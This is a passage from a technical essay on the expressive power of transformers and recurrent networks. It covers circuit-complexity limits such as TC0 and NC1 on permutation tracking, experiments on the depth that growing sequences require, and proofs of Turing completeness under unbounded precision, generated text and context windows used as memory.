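It is harder to say which everyday problems are out of reach, and the answer depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. The standard example is keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes it with balls. Suppose five balls lie in order, and the instructions are to swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The arrangement changes from 12345 to 32145, then to 32541, and finally to 34521, so ball 5 ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps are made in the opposite order, it ends up in position 1.

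The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. Parity is the same kind of problem with two objects, where each 1 in the input swaps them and each 0 leaves them alone. Order makes no difference there, so counting the 1s gives the answer in constant depth.

In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. The idea is to make permutations do logic. Let σ move the ball in position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let τ move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. To compute x AND y, write a list of four instructions:

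1. if x is true, apply σ
2. if y is true, apply τ
3. if x is true, undo σ
4. if y is true, undo τ

If x is false, only τ and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y is false, σ and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both are true, nothing cancels because the order matters. The result then moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is again a single cycle through all five positions, so after relabeling it can be used as σ or τ in a larger list. Each level of AND makes the list four times as long, and NOT and OR need only small changes. A formula with log n levels becomes a list of about 4^(log n) = n² instructions. A constant-depth threshold circuit for long lists of permutations would therefore evaluate every such formula in constant depth, and TC0 would equal NC1.

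Four objects are not enough, because after three levels of nesting the instructions always cancel out. The permutations of four objects form a solvable group, one that breaks down into pieces in which order does not matter. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) states that composing elements of a solvable group is in TC0, while for any non-solvable group it is complete for NC1, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to it. The smallest non-solvable group is A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

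Merrill and colleagues show that ordinary tasks can contain this problem, such as tracking a list as a Python program swaps its entries or following a story in which five people trade coins. They also prove it for chess, using a board on which 12 moves swap two pieces. The chess proof uses a notation that gives only the starting and target squares, and they say that standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

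If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many bits per value can follow such rearrangements at every length. If they are equal, there are constant-depth circuits for the task that nobody has found. Other limits depend on other conjectures. For example, if TC0 differs from P, these transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations of every size.

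### How long an input a given depth can handle

The theorem shows that any fixed depth eventually fails as inputs grow, but not at what length a particular network fails. That length could be fifty tokens or fifty billion.

A simple way to handle longer sequences of permutations with added depth is to combine neighboring pairs of instructions into single permutations, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. This grouping keeps the instructions in order, so the answer is the same as applying them one at a time. Each combination is a lookup in a small table, with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries for A5.

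The same method works for every finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states and no tape. Each input symbol defines a table of which state follows which, and two such tables combine into one. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on n symbols with depth proportional to log n and modest width. They call a solution with far fewer layers than steps a shortcut. When the automaton involves only solvable groups, a shortcut of constant depth exists. Parity takes one layer, and tracking a marker that moves left and right between two walls takes two. In general, though, their constant-depth construction needs a width that grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

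In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how many layers the logarithmic solution needs. A looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can do it in 8 × log n + 9 layers, with log n rounded up. It has to work out afresh in each round which positions are still in play. If each layer has its own weights, the round number can be built in, and 4 × log n + 5 layers are enough. By this formula a 32-layer transformer can simulate any finite automaton on 64 symbols, and an 80-layer one on about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, figures that leave out the rounding.)

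They make a similar claim about determining whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. The method is again logarithmic, looking for paths of length 1, then 2, then 4, and so on. They conclude that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But padding is a tighter limit than depth, because the construction also requires n³ padding tokens, or about 2 million for 128 points and 10^28 for 2.1 billion.

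These results qualify the claim that a forward pass cannot carry out a long chain of steps from a short description, because whether it can depends on the kind of computation as well as the number of steps. If the chain's memory has a fixed number of possible states, the chain can always be shortened to about log n rounds, so a few dozen layers can compute the result of thousands of steps. The chains that seem to resist shortening have a memory that grows with the input. One example is evaluating an arbitrary circuit given as input, since every gate may depend on the results of many earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even transformers whose depth grows like log n cannot do this unless every problem in P can be solved in parallel with very little depth, which most theorists doubt.

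### What trained networks do

The theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Whether training finds such a setting is an empirical question, which researchers have mostly studied by training small transformers from scratch on a single task.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata over sequences of 100 symbols. Each network saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so it could not memorize the answers. For every automaton, including ones based on A5 and on all permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Automata in which the order of the symbols matters needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, and some runs got worse after improving, so the best run's accuracy does not represent a typical run.

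The shortcuts also generalized poorly. On parity, accuracy fell when the proportion of 1s moved away from the even mix used in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. This is probably because the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether the count is odd, which fails for counts it has rarely seen. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, kept perfect accuracy in the same tests. A network can therefore match a short program almost perfectly on the training distribution while using a method that fails outside it.

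In experiments from 2024, Merrill and colleagues measured how the required depth changes with sequence length. They compared three groups of 60 elements each, so that only the structure of the group differed: addition modulo 60, in which order doesn't matter; a solvable group in which order matters; and A5. For each length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that gave at least 90% accuracy on whole sequences. A recurrent network needed one layer for all three groups at every length tested. Transformers needed more layers as sequences grew, both for A5 and for the solvable group in which order matters.

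That last result is a reason for caution in treating the experiment as confirmation of the theorem. The solvable group's problem is in TC0, so the theorem does not predict that transformers will need more depth for it. Merrill and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to express everything in TC0, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but be hard to learn. Either way, if transformers in an experiment need more depth as inputs grow, that is not by itself a sign that the problem lies outside TC0.

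The same experiments included state-space models, a rival to transformers that looks recurrent because it passes a state from token to token. Two common versions, S4 and Mamba, needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers did, and Merrill and colleagues proved that both are in TC0. Their state updates are simple enough to compute in parallel, which makes training fast but removes the long chain of dependent steps. These results fit a conjecture in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that any architecture as easy to parallelize as the transformer will have similar limits. When Merrill and colleagues modified a state-space model so that each token could change the state in a more general way, one layer learned all three groups.

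The most precise measurements come from Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper. They trained transformers on 100 million A5 sequences of up to 1,024 elements and recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95%, taking the best run for each size. One series of networks had width 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The results fitted

layers = 4.8 × log n − 15.8,

with an r² of 0.93 (an r² of 1 would be a perfect fit). Each doubling of the length therefore cost about five layers, slightly more than the four in their construction. On this line, 6 layers reach about 23 elements and 24 layers about 310. The line also gives 16 layers for a length of 100, which was the depth of the largest networks that Liu and colleagues had trained at that length, though the two papers measured accuracy differently.

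In the other series, depth stayed at 6 and width varied from 128 to 1,024. Each doubling of the width added only about seven elements. According to the fitted line, a 6-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to reach 310 elements. Four widths are too few to make that extrapolation reliable, but the theory predicts the contrast with depth.

Extending the depth formula to a million elements gives about 80 layers, the same number as in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. If the formula held that far, fixed depth would hardly restrict this task in practice. But the formula comes from networks trained only on this task, and a language model has to fit permutation tracking into the same layers as everything else it has learned.

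## The case for Turing completeness with unbounded precision

A class of networks is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some network in the class accepts the same inputs. A network can escape the limits of fixed depth if it can run for more steps on harder problems and store its intermediate results. The classical proofs of Turing completeness allow both by letting the network run until it finishes and letting the numbers inside it have as many digits as the computation needs.

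The first proofs were about recurrent networks. In *Turing computability with neural nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) simulated a universal Turing machine with fewer than 100,000 neurons, but the simulation ran exponentially slower than the machine. Their 1992 paper, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, reduced the network to 1,058 neurons and the running time to about four updates per step of the simulated machine, plus a number of updates proportional to the length of the input.

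At each update, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous values of all neurons and the current input, then applies a function σ. This function turns negative sums into 0 and sums above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights are fixed rational numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that T updates of N neurons unroll into a circuit of N × T such units, with the same weights in every layer. A million updates of the universal network would give about a billion units, but because the network is a loop, a longer run needs no additional weights.

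### A tape stored in two numbers

Since the number of neurons is fixed, an unbounded tape has to fit into the digits of their values. Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the head into two stacks, which are lists where only the first item, the top, is accessible. To move the head right, the machine removes ("pops") the top symbol of the right stack and places ("pushes") it on the left one. Each stack occupies one neuron.

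If a stack holds the bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with b₁ on top, the neuron has the value

q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

In base 4, each 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3. An empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0, 1 is 0.313 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 55/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | σ(4q − 2) | σ(23/16) = 1, so the top is 1 |
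| Check for symbols | σ(4q) | σ(55/16) = 1, so the stack is not empty |
| Pop the top | 4q − 2b₁ − 1 | 7/16, the stack 0, 1 |
| Push a bit b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 | For b = 0: 119/256, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Every formula is a weighted sum plus a constant, with σ applied where necessary, so neurons can compute it. Base 4 also leaves a gap between the codes, because a stack with 0 on top has a code below 1/2 and a stack with 1 on top has a code of at least 3/4. In ordinary binary, 0.0111…1 and 0.1000 can be arbitrarily close although their first digits differ, and no neuron with fixed weights could reliably distinguish them.

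The network also has to choose between operations. Multiplying by a control signal would do this, and the researcher Jordan Pollack had conjectured that universality requires such products. Siegelmann and Sontag use large negative numbers instead. Let c be 1 if the network should pop the stack and 0 if it should leave it alone. The new value is

σ( σ(4q − 2b₁ + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) ).

When c = 1, the first inner term is 4q − 2b₁ − 1, the popped stack, and the second is 0 because q is less than 1. When c = 0, the sum inside the first term is negative, so that term is 0, and the second is q. A few more neurons store the machine's current state and compute c from that state and the tops of the stacks.

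### What the stack costs in bits

Each symbol takes two bits, so a 16-bit floating-point number, which has 11 significant bits, can hold any five symbols. It can hold a sixth if the top symbol is 0, because the code for 0 starts with a zero bit, which doesn't count as significant. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits and can hold any 26 symbols.

Suppose a 16-bit neuron holds a stack of five 1s, so that q = 1023/1024. Pushing another 1 should give 4095/4096, but that number lies exactly halfway between the neighboring 16-bit values 4094/4096 and 1, and the standard rule rounds it to 1. Popping the stack then gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, the same value as before. However many times the network pops the stack, the top symbol will still be 1, so a program that must empty the stack before halting will never halt.

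A different error occurs if the bottom symbol is a 0. The stack 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 has the value 1021/1024, and pushing a 1 should give 4093/4096. This rounds to 4092/4096, which equals 1023/1024, the code for five 1s. Rounding has removed the 0 but left a valid stack, so the network cannot detect the error. With 64-bit numbers, the network first fails when it pushes a 27th symbol. Other small disturbances cause similar errors, because each pop multiplies any error in q by four.

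Weights such as 4, −2 and 1/4 fit in a few bits. But the neurons' values need unlimited precision while the network runs, and a finite set of trained weights doesn't provide it.

A network could instead use a separate neuron for each cell of the tape, but then the number of neurons would limit the length of the tape. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hidden state of 2,560 numbers with 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits in total. A recurrent network with such a state is a finite automaton with at most 2^40,960 states. With a limit that large, being a finite automaton is hardly a restriction by itself. But the network cannot run the same stack program on ever longer inputs, as the network in the proof can.

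### Weights with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag limit the weights to rational numbers so that a Turing machine can simulate the network. A network with arbitrary real weights can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

Take the undecidable problem from the discussion of circuit families, which asks whether machine number n outputs 1 when its input is a row of n ones. Let aₙ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The infinite sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … defines a real number in the same way as a stack does:

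w = (2a₁ + 1)/4 + (2a₂ + 1)/4² + (2a₃ + 1)/4³ + …

A network with w as one of its weights can find the answer for machine n by copying w into a stack, popping n − 1 symbols and reading the next one. No program can print the digits of w, but w is a real number, so the definition of the network allows it as a weight.

The same method works for any yes-or-no function of bit strings, although it may be slow. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the answer for one of them may lie exponentially deep in the stack. In polynomial time the network can use only polynomially many digits of w, which serve as an advice string, so real-weight networks that run in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in P/poly. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) also proposed in *Analog computation via neural networks* that no reasonable analog computer is more powerful than such networks, apart from polynomial differences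 in speed.

Critics take the result as evidence against the idealization. The logician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that these networks produce uncomputable answers only because someone put uncomputable numbers into them. The thousandth answer changes w by about 10^(−602), far less than anyone could measure or set in a physical device. If digits like these determine what a network can do, the theorem is about real numbers and has little to do with networks.

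This objection is decisive against real weights but applies only partly to rational ones. The rational network contains no hidden answers, and its values have finitely many digits at every step. But it too requires a neuron to use digits of any size without error, which already fails at the sixth symbol in 16-bit arithmetic.

### A tape recovered from earlier outputs

Transformers have no stored state to update, so a proof that they are Turing complete has to represent the Turing machine's tape another way. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that transformers are Turing complete if they have positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's position. In a longer version, *Attention is Turing Complete*, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) say that the result rests exclusively on the network's capacity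 "to compute and access internal dense representations of the data". The network needs no external memory and has a fixed number of neurons and weights.

They use the original transformer design of 2017. An encoder reads the whole input at once, and a decoder then produces outputs one at a time, taking its earlier outputs into account. In their construction, each output represents one step of the Turing machine and records the machine's state and the symbol under its head. The decoder has three layers, and to produce the next output they do the following:

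1. The first layer applies the transition function. From the state and the symbol it computes the new state, the symbol to write and the direction of the next move.
2. The second layer works out where the head is. The head's position is the sum of its moves so far, and attention can obtain this, up to a known factor, by averaging over the earlier steps.
3. The third layer finds the most recent step at which the head was on the cell it is about to read, and copies the symbol written there.

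Because of the last step, the network doesn't need to store the tape. Suppose the head has visited cells 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 and now returns to cell 2. It last visited that cell at the fourth step, so the cell still contains what the machine wrote then. The network attends to the fourth step and copies the symbol. If the head has never visited a cell, the network takes the symbol from the input, or uses a blank if the cell is beyond the end of the input.

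The construction is small. For a machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, each vector has 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries. A network that simulates a parity machine with three states and three symbols therefore uses vectors of 29 entries. It has one encoder layer and three decoder layers, and these sizes stay the same for inputs of every length.

The proof relies on hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call hard attention crucial to the proof in its present form.

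### A transformer that imitates a recurrent network

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, give a proof they call arguably simpler. Recurrent networks are Turing complete, so it is enough to show that a transformer can simulate any recurrent network. Their transformer has one encoder layer and one decoder layer. At step t, the decoder's output contains the recurrent network's hidden state and the number t + 1. The attention score for input position i is −|i − (t + 1)|, which is highest when i = t + 1, so the decoder retrieves the symbol the recurrent network would read next. The decoder's feed-forward part then computes the new hidden state. After the last input symbol, attention stays on an end marker while the simulation continues.

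The result also holds for transformers without positional encodings, if each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Such a network tracks each symbol's share of the text so far. If the text is a start marker followed by a, b, a, the share of a goes from 0 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/2, and the share of b goes from 0 to 0, then 1/3, then 1/4. Only the share of the symbol just read increases, so that symbol can be identified from the changes. The construction also carries a number that halves at every step and would become 0 at step 25 in a standard 16-bit format.

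This transformer's output vector contains the recurrent network's whole hidden state, so the transformer needs the same numerical precision. If the recurrent network stores its tape in the digits of two neurons, so does the transformer.

### Labels, tapes and the number of steps

These proofs use unbounded precision in two different ways. Siegelmann and Sontag's network, and the transformer that imitates it, store the tape in a number, so the bits needed grow in proportion to the memory the machine uses. The construction of Pérez and colleagues uses numbers to label steps and cells. A label for one of T steps takes about log₂ T bits, and calculations with labels need only a constant factor more.

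The table compares the two for a machine that uses a lot of memory and one that mostly uses time.

| Simulated machine | Bits in a neuron that stores a stack | Bits in a step label | Earlier outputs the transformer has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps on 1 million cells | Up to 2 million | 20 | 1 million |
| 1 trillion steps on 1,000 cells | Up to 2,000 | 40 | 1 trillion |

The transformer needs less precision because it keeps its entire history instead of the current tape. In the second example, its memory is a billion times larger than the machine's. It also compares each new step with all the earlier ones, so a million steps take about half a trillion comparisons.

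Logarithmic growth in precision is much easier to accept. A 64-bit float can store a stack of only 26 symbols, but it can give distinct labels to about 9 × 10^15 steps. Rounding makes the practical limit lower than this count suggests, because a network also has to compute attention scores from the labels. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) argue in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that rounding can break existing logarithmic-precision constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits.

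The other unbounded resource is the number of decoding steps. Pérez and colleagues define a network as accepting an input if its r-th output is an accepting one for some number r, with no limit on r set in advance. They also require that a Turing machine can quickly compute the encoding of the input and check whether an output is final, so that the main computation can't be hidden in either of those steps.

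These theorems do not contradict the TC0 bound on a single forward pass, because the Turing-complete transformer makes a pass for every step of the machine it simulates. In the 2021 version, each decoder output must also represent a letter from a finite alphabet. Information then moves from step to step only as a growing sequence of letters, much as it does when a language model reads back its own text. The transformer of Bhattamishra and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its outputs contain numbers of unlimited length.

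In all these constructions, a longer run needs no extra weights. The universal prior likewise does not penalize running time, whereas a longer computation in a single forward pass does require more weights. If training produced networks like these, they could represent a short program with few weights even if it ran for a very long time, but the proofs give no reason to think that it does. Pérez and colleagues note that Turing completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice.

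### Whether the idealization describes an architecture

Defenders reply that these theorems describe an architecture rather than a device, just as the theory of Turing machines describes computers although no computer has an infinite tape. In their survey of transformer theory, Kolaitis and Sengupta defend unbounded input length this way. They treat transformers like finite automata, which have no maximum input length, while acknowledging that real context windows have a fixed size, such as 256,000 tokens. Pérez and colleagues add that an idealized proof can show which parts of an architecture are strictly needed and which might be changed.

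A transformer's residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that transformers are not Turing complete without the residual connection that lets the decoder combine what it retrieves from the input with its own earlier results. To test whether trained models also need this connection, they trained small transformers to read a number and output the next five. Given 42, the full model answered 43, 44, 45, 46, 47, while a model without the connection answered 27 five times. Removing a different residual connection, which is not needed for Turing completeness, barely affected counting. In German-to-English translation, removing the essential connection lowered the score from 32.9 to 24.1, and removing the other lowered it to 30.6.

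This is decent evidence that analyzing components is useful, but weaker evidence for the idealization, because the failure does not depend on unlimited precision. If the input is a single number, a decoder that cannot combine it with earlier results retrieves the same vector every time and must give the same answer.

The comparison with computers fits step labels better than stacks. A computer that runs out of memory can get more while its program stays the same. Doubling the number of bits squares the number of steps that a network can label, but it only doubles the length of a tape stored in stacks, and every neuron that handles the stack needs the extra digits. No realistic number format would give a network that relies on stacks a useful amount of memory.

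Pérez and colleagues show that the original transformer result fails with a fixed number of bits. Without positional encodings, their transformer's output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input, so it cannot distinguish "ab" from "abab". Positional labels help only if they are all different. Suppose the labels repeat every 1,000 positions because precision runs out. A text of 1,000 symbols and the same text written twice then contain every combination of symbol and label in the same proportions, so the network gives both the same output after any number of steps. If the text has an odd number of a's, the doubled text has an even number, so the network cannot compute whether the number of a's is odd or even. Later proofs establish Turing completeness with constant precision under other assumptions.

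Unlimited precision may not be enough either if attention is soft. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, study softmax transformers with infinite precision that generate text before answering. They prove that changing one token before the last in an input of n tokens changes the output of an L-layer network by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the network. As n grows, this shrinks to zero. In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the answer, so no single network can solve arithmetic problems of every length and always prefer the correct token by some fixed margin. Hard attention avoids this, because it can put all its weight on one position however long the text is.

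However, the bound is asymptotic, like the opposing completeness theorems, and implies little about present models. With 32 layers and C = 1, the expression does not fall below 1 until the input has about 10^68 tokens.

### Recurrent networks with finite precision

In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found that different designs of recurrent network have different abilities when precision is finite and the network updates only once for each input symbol. These differences do not appear in the idealized theory, where even a simple recurrent network is universal because it has unlimited precision and time.

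The designs differ in their ability to count. To check that a row of a's is followed by the same number of b's, a network can add 1 for every a, subtract 1 for every b, and test whether the total is 0. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) can do this because it can add to a stored number without shrinking it. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) cannot store a growing total because it replaces its stored value with a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1. Weiss and her co-authors also found that LSTMs learn to count when trained on such tasks.

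The precision a counter needs grows as it does for a step label, since storing a total of n takes about log₂ n bits. A counter with a fixed number of bits is also finite, but its limit is far beyond the length of ordinary texts. A 32-bit float can count into the millions, but when used as a stack it is guaranteed to hold only 12 symbols.

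## The case for Turing completeness with generated text and external memory

A network can store a growing memory as text, writing it one token at a time and reading it back, instead of keeping it in the digits of its numbers. The weights and the precision can then stay fixed however long the computation runs. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove the strongest version of this claim. For every Turing machine, there is a transformer with a fixed number of weights and a fixed precision that gives the same answers on inputs of every length, provided its context window is long enough. If the machine is universal, a single transformer can compute any computable function when its prompt describes the right program.

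### A context window used as a queue

The proof uses the Post machine, a model of computation that Emil Post described in 1936. It has a queue instead of a tape with a movable head, and symbols join the queue at the back and leave at the front. At each step the machine removes the front symbol, looks up that symbol and the machine's current state in a finite table, changes state, and adds a symbol at the back. To simulate a Turing machine, it stores the tape in the queue as a loop. Moving right takes one step because the next cell is already at the front, but moving left can take a full turn of the queue.

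A transformer with a sliding window works in a similar way, since each new token enters at one end and the oldest drops out at the other. Li and Wang pad the input with blanks so that the queue always holds exactly s symbols, and they give the transformer a window of s tokens. Each token represents a symbol together with a state. The transformer has one layer and one attention head, and it generates a token as follows:

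1. The positional encoding labels the oldest token in the window 2, the newest 1, and all others 0.
2. Attention puts all its weight on the token with the highest label, which is the oldest, and copies its symbol to the newest position. That position now holds the front symbol of the queue and the machine's current state.
3. The feed-forward part looks up this pair in the machine's table and outputs the new symbol and the new state as the next token.

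Until the window is full, no token has the label 2, so attention stays on the newest token and the network outputs blanks to pad the input.

Suppose the network has to find the parity of the string 101 with a window of four tokens. The machine's state is either "even" or "odd" and starts as "even". The machine switches state when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and stops when it reads a blank.

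| Token | Oldest symbol in the window | State before | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | Window not yet full | Even | Blank, even |
| 5th | 1 | Even | 0, odd |
| 6th | 0 | Odd | 0, odd |
| 7th | 1 | Odd | 0, even |
| 8th | Blank | Even | Stop, the answer is "even" |

For 1,000 bits, the same weights do the job with a window of 1,001 tokens.

The converse is easier to prove. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing the last s(n) tokens and using about the same amount of space for scratch work. Transformers of constant size with a window proportional to s(n) therefore solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with tape proportional to s(n), as long as s(n) is at least n. Li and Wang write this as WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]. For example, a window of polynomial length is enough to solve Sokoban puzzles, which probably take more than polynomial time.

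In earlier proofs, the window had to grow with the running time. For a machine that runs for a trillion steps on 1,000 cells, the transformer of Pérez and colleagues keeps a trillion earlier outputs, while Li and Wang's needs a window of roughly 1,000 tokens. However, Li and Wang's transformer may have to cycle through the whole queue for every step of the machine, so it generates up to t × s tokens for t steps on s cells, or about 10^15 in this example. Li and Wang leave open whether about t tokens would be enough with the same window.

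The positional encoding does change with the window's length, because the label 2 has to go to the token s − 1 places back. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for the encoding and change nothing else. Specifying s takes about log₂ s bits, or 20 bits for a window of a million tokens, so the network's description grows only slightly as the window gets longer.

### What a given number of steps buys

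In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how much power a transformer gains as it generates more text. The table combines their results with those in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision.

| Tokens generated for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
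| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite automaton solves, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds little because few different texts are possible. With a vocabulary of two tokens, ten generated tokens can form only 1,024 texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, keep the one in which every token matches what the network would have generated, and read off the answer. In general, the number of texts is a fixed power of n, so the circuit still has polynomial size and constant depth.

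With n tokens, the network can write down the state of an automaton after every input symbol. This solves the five-ball problem, because the network can write out the arrangement after each swap and get the next with one lookup. For 1,024 swaps, it writes 1,024 arrangements. To handle the same length in a single pass, it would need about 32 layers, according to the line that Merrill and Sabharwal later fitted to their experiments. The upper limit in this row comes from memory. A text of about n tokens fits into memory proportional to n, and the languages that a nondeterministic Turing machine can recognize with that much memory are the context-sensitive languages.

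A network with a fixed number of layers probably lacks the depth to evaluate an arbitrary circuit directly, but it can do so with polynomially many generated tokens by writing down the value of one gate after another. More generally, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) states that about r tokens suffice for any computation of r steps on a multitape Turing machine, and that such a machine can simulate r generated tokens in about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the input length.

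### Ordinary attention and rounded numbers

Li and Wang use hard attention, as do Merrill and Sabharwal, but deployed models use softmax attention and round their numbers. In principle, multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes softmax approximate hard attention, because the best position then gets nearly all the weight. But in most earlier proofs the gap between the best score and the next best shrinks as the text grows, so the constant would have to become unrealistically large.

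Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by writing each position in binary, with one digit per entry of the vector, and by keeping the internal values at −1, 0 or 1. The right position's attention score then exceeds the others by a clear margin at every length. If the margin is 20 after scaling, a million competing positions together get at most 10^6 × e^(−20), or about 0.2% of the attention.

Their network has to grow a little because later positions have numbers with more digits. Its depth and width are proportional to log t, where t is the largest number of steps it must handle, and the number of weights is proportional to (log t)³. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the logarithm, which multiplies the number of weights by about eight. The precision it needs grows only with log log t, and Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that 16-bit values in the BF16 format are enough for texts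 of up to about 10^38 tokens.

They also analyze summarized chain of thought, in which the model ends each stretch of text with a summary, discards everything before the summary, and continues from there. The window then needs to hold only about as much as the simulated machine's memory, as in Li and Wang's proof, but the model generates a number of tokens proportional to t instead of t × s. The network's size depends on the logarithm of s.

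The next table compares the proofs for a machine that takes t steps on s cells. It includes a 2026 proof by Hongjian Jiang and three co-authors, which Brösamle and Eckstein call the only one they know of for softmax transformers with fixed size and weights.

| Proof | Bits per value | Window | Tokens generated | Attention | Unusual assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Exact rational numbers, with labels of about log t bits | Input and all outputs | t | Hard | Separate encoder and decoder |
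| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | t | t | Hard, averaging over ties | Modified layer normalization |
| Li and Wang | Constant | s | t × s | Hard, averaging over ties | A new positional encoding for each window length |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full text | log log t | t | t | Softmax | Depth and width grow with log t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | log log s | s | t | Softmax | Depth and width grow with log s |
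| Jiang and co-authors | t | Exponential in t | Exponential in t | Softmax | None about the network's size |

Entries containing t or s omit constant factors. No row can combine constant precision, a constant window and a constant number of weights.

### When the window is fixed too

A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed precision and a fixed context window. If it always picks the most likely next token, the contents of the window determine that token and therefore the next contents of the window. The model is then a finite automaton whose states are the possible contents of the window. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of N tokens, there are about V^N such states. After generating that many tokens, the model has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever.

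For the illustrative model, this is the 10^38,500 calculated earlier. At 17,000 tokens per second, the speed of the Taalas chip, a model running since the Big Bang would have written fewer than 10^22 tokens. A model can fall into a loop much earlier, but the finite number of windows does not make a loop inevitable within any practical length of time.

The limit on memory is much tighter, because the same model's window holds only about 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. Suppose the model must decide whether two strings of 200,000 random bits are the same, and it reads them in pieces, keeping only what fits in the window. There are 2^200,000 possible first strings but only about 2^128,000 possible windows, so many different first strings must leave the model with the same window. The model can't tell these strings apart, so its answer will be wrong for some second strings. A window of a million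 tokens raises the limit to about 2 megabytes, which is still small for a computer.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, focus their criticism on the fixed window. They distinguish a fixed system, one model with one method of managing its text, from a scaling family, in which the window or the precision grows with the input. Most proofs of Turing completeness, including Li and Wang's, concern scaling families. In their view, such proofs give useful bounds on resources but do not show that any single system is Turing complete, much as a family of ever larger circuits does not make any one circuit universal.

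The comparison with circuits holds for deployed models but is less convincing for Li and Wang's proof. They treat the context window as tape, and a Turing machine stays the same machine when it uses more tape. A circuit needs more gates for longer inputs, whereas their transformer keeps the same weights and changes one number in a formula. Whether the transformer counts as one system across window sizes depends largely on whether the window is part of the network or part of its storage.

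Cui and colleagues also show that a network with a fixed window and fixed precision can be part of a universal system if something outside it stores the rest of the text. The power of the system then depends on the method of storage:

| What the system does with its text | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary that fits into the window | No more than a finite automaton |
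| Treats the text as a queue and adds one token at the back for each one it removes | Exactly what a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the input |
| Does the same but may add two tokens at a time | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |
| Lets the model read and write an unlimited memory | Everything that a Turing machine can compute |

In the second row, memory is limited because the queue never gets longer than the input. Adding two tokens for each one removed lets the queue grow. A window of two tokens is enough for the second and third rows.

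The first row does not contradict Brösamle and Eckstein's result on summaries, because their window grows with the memory that the problem needs.

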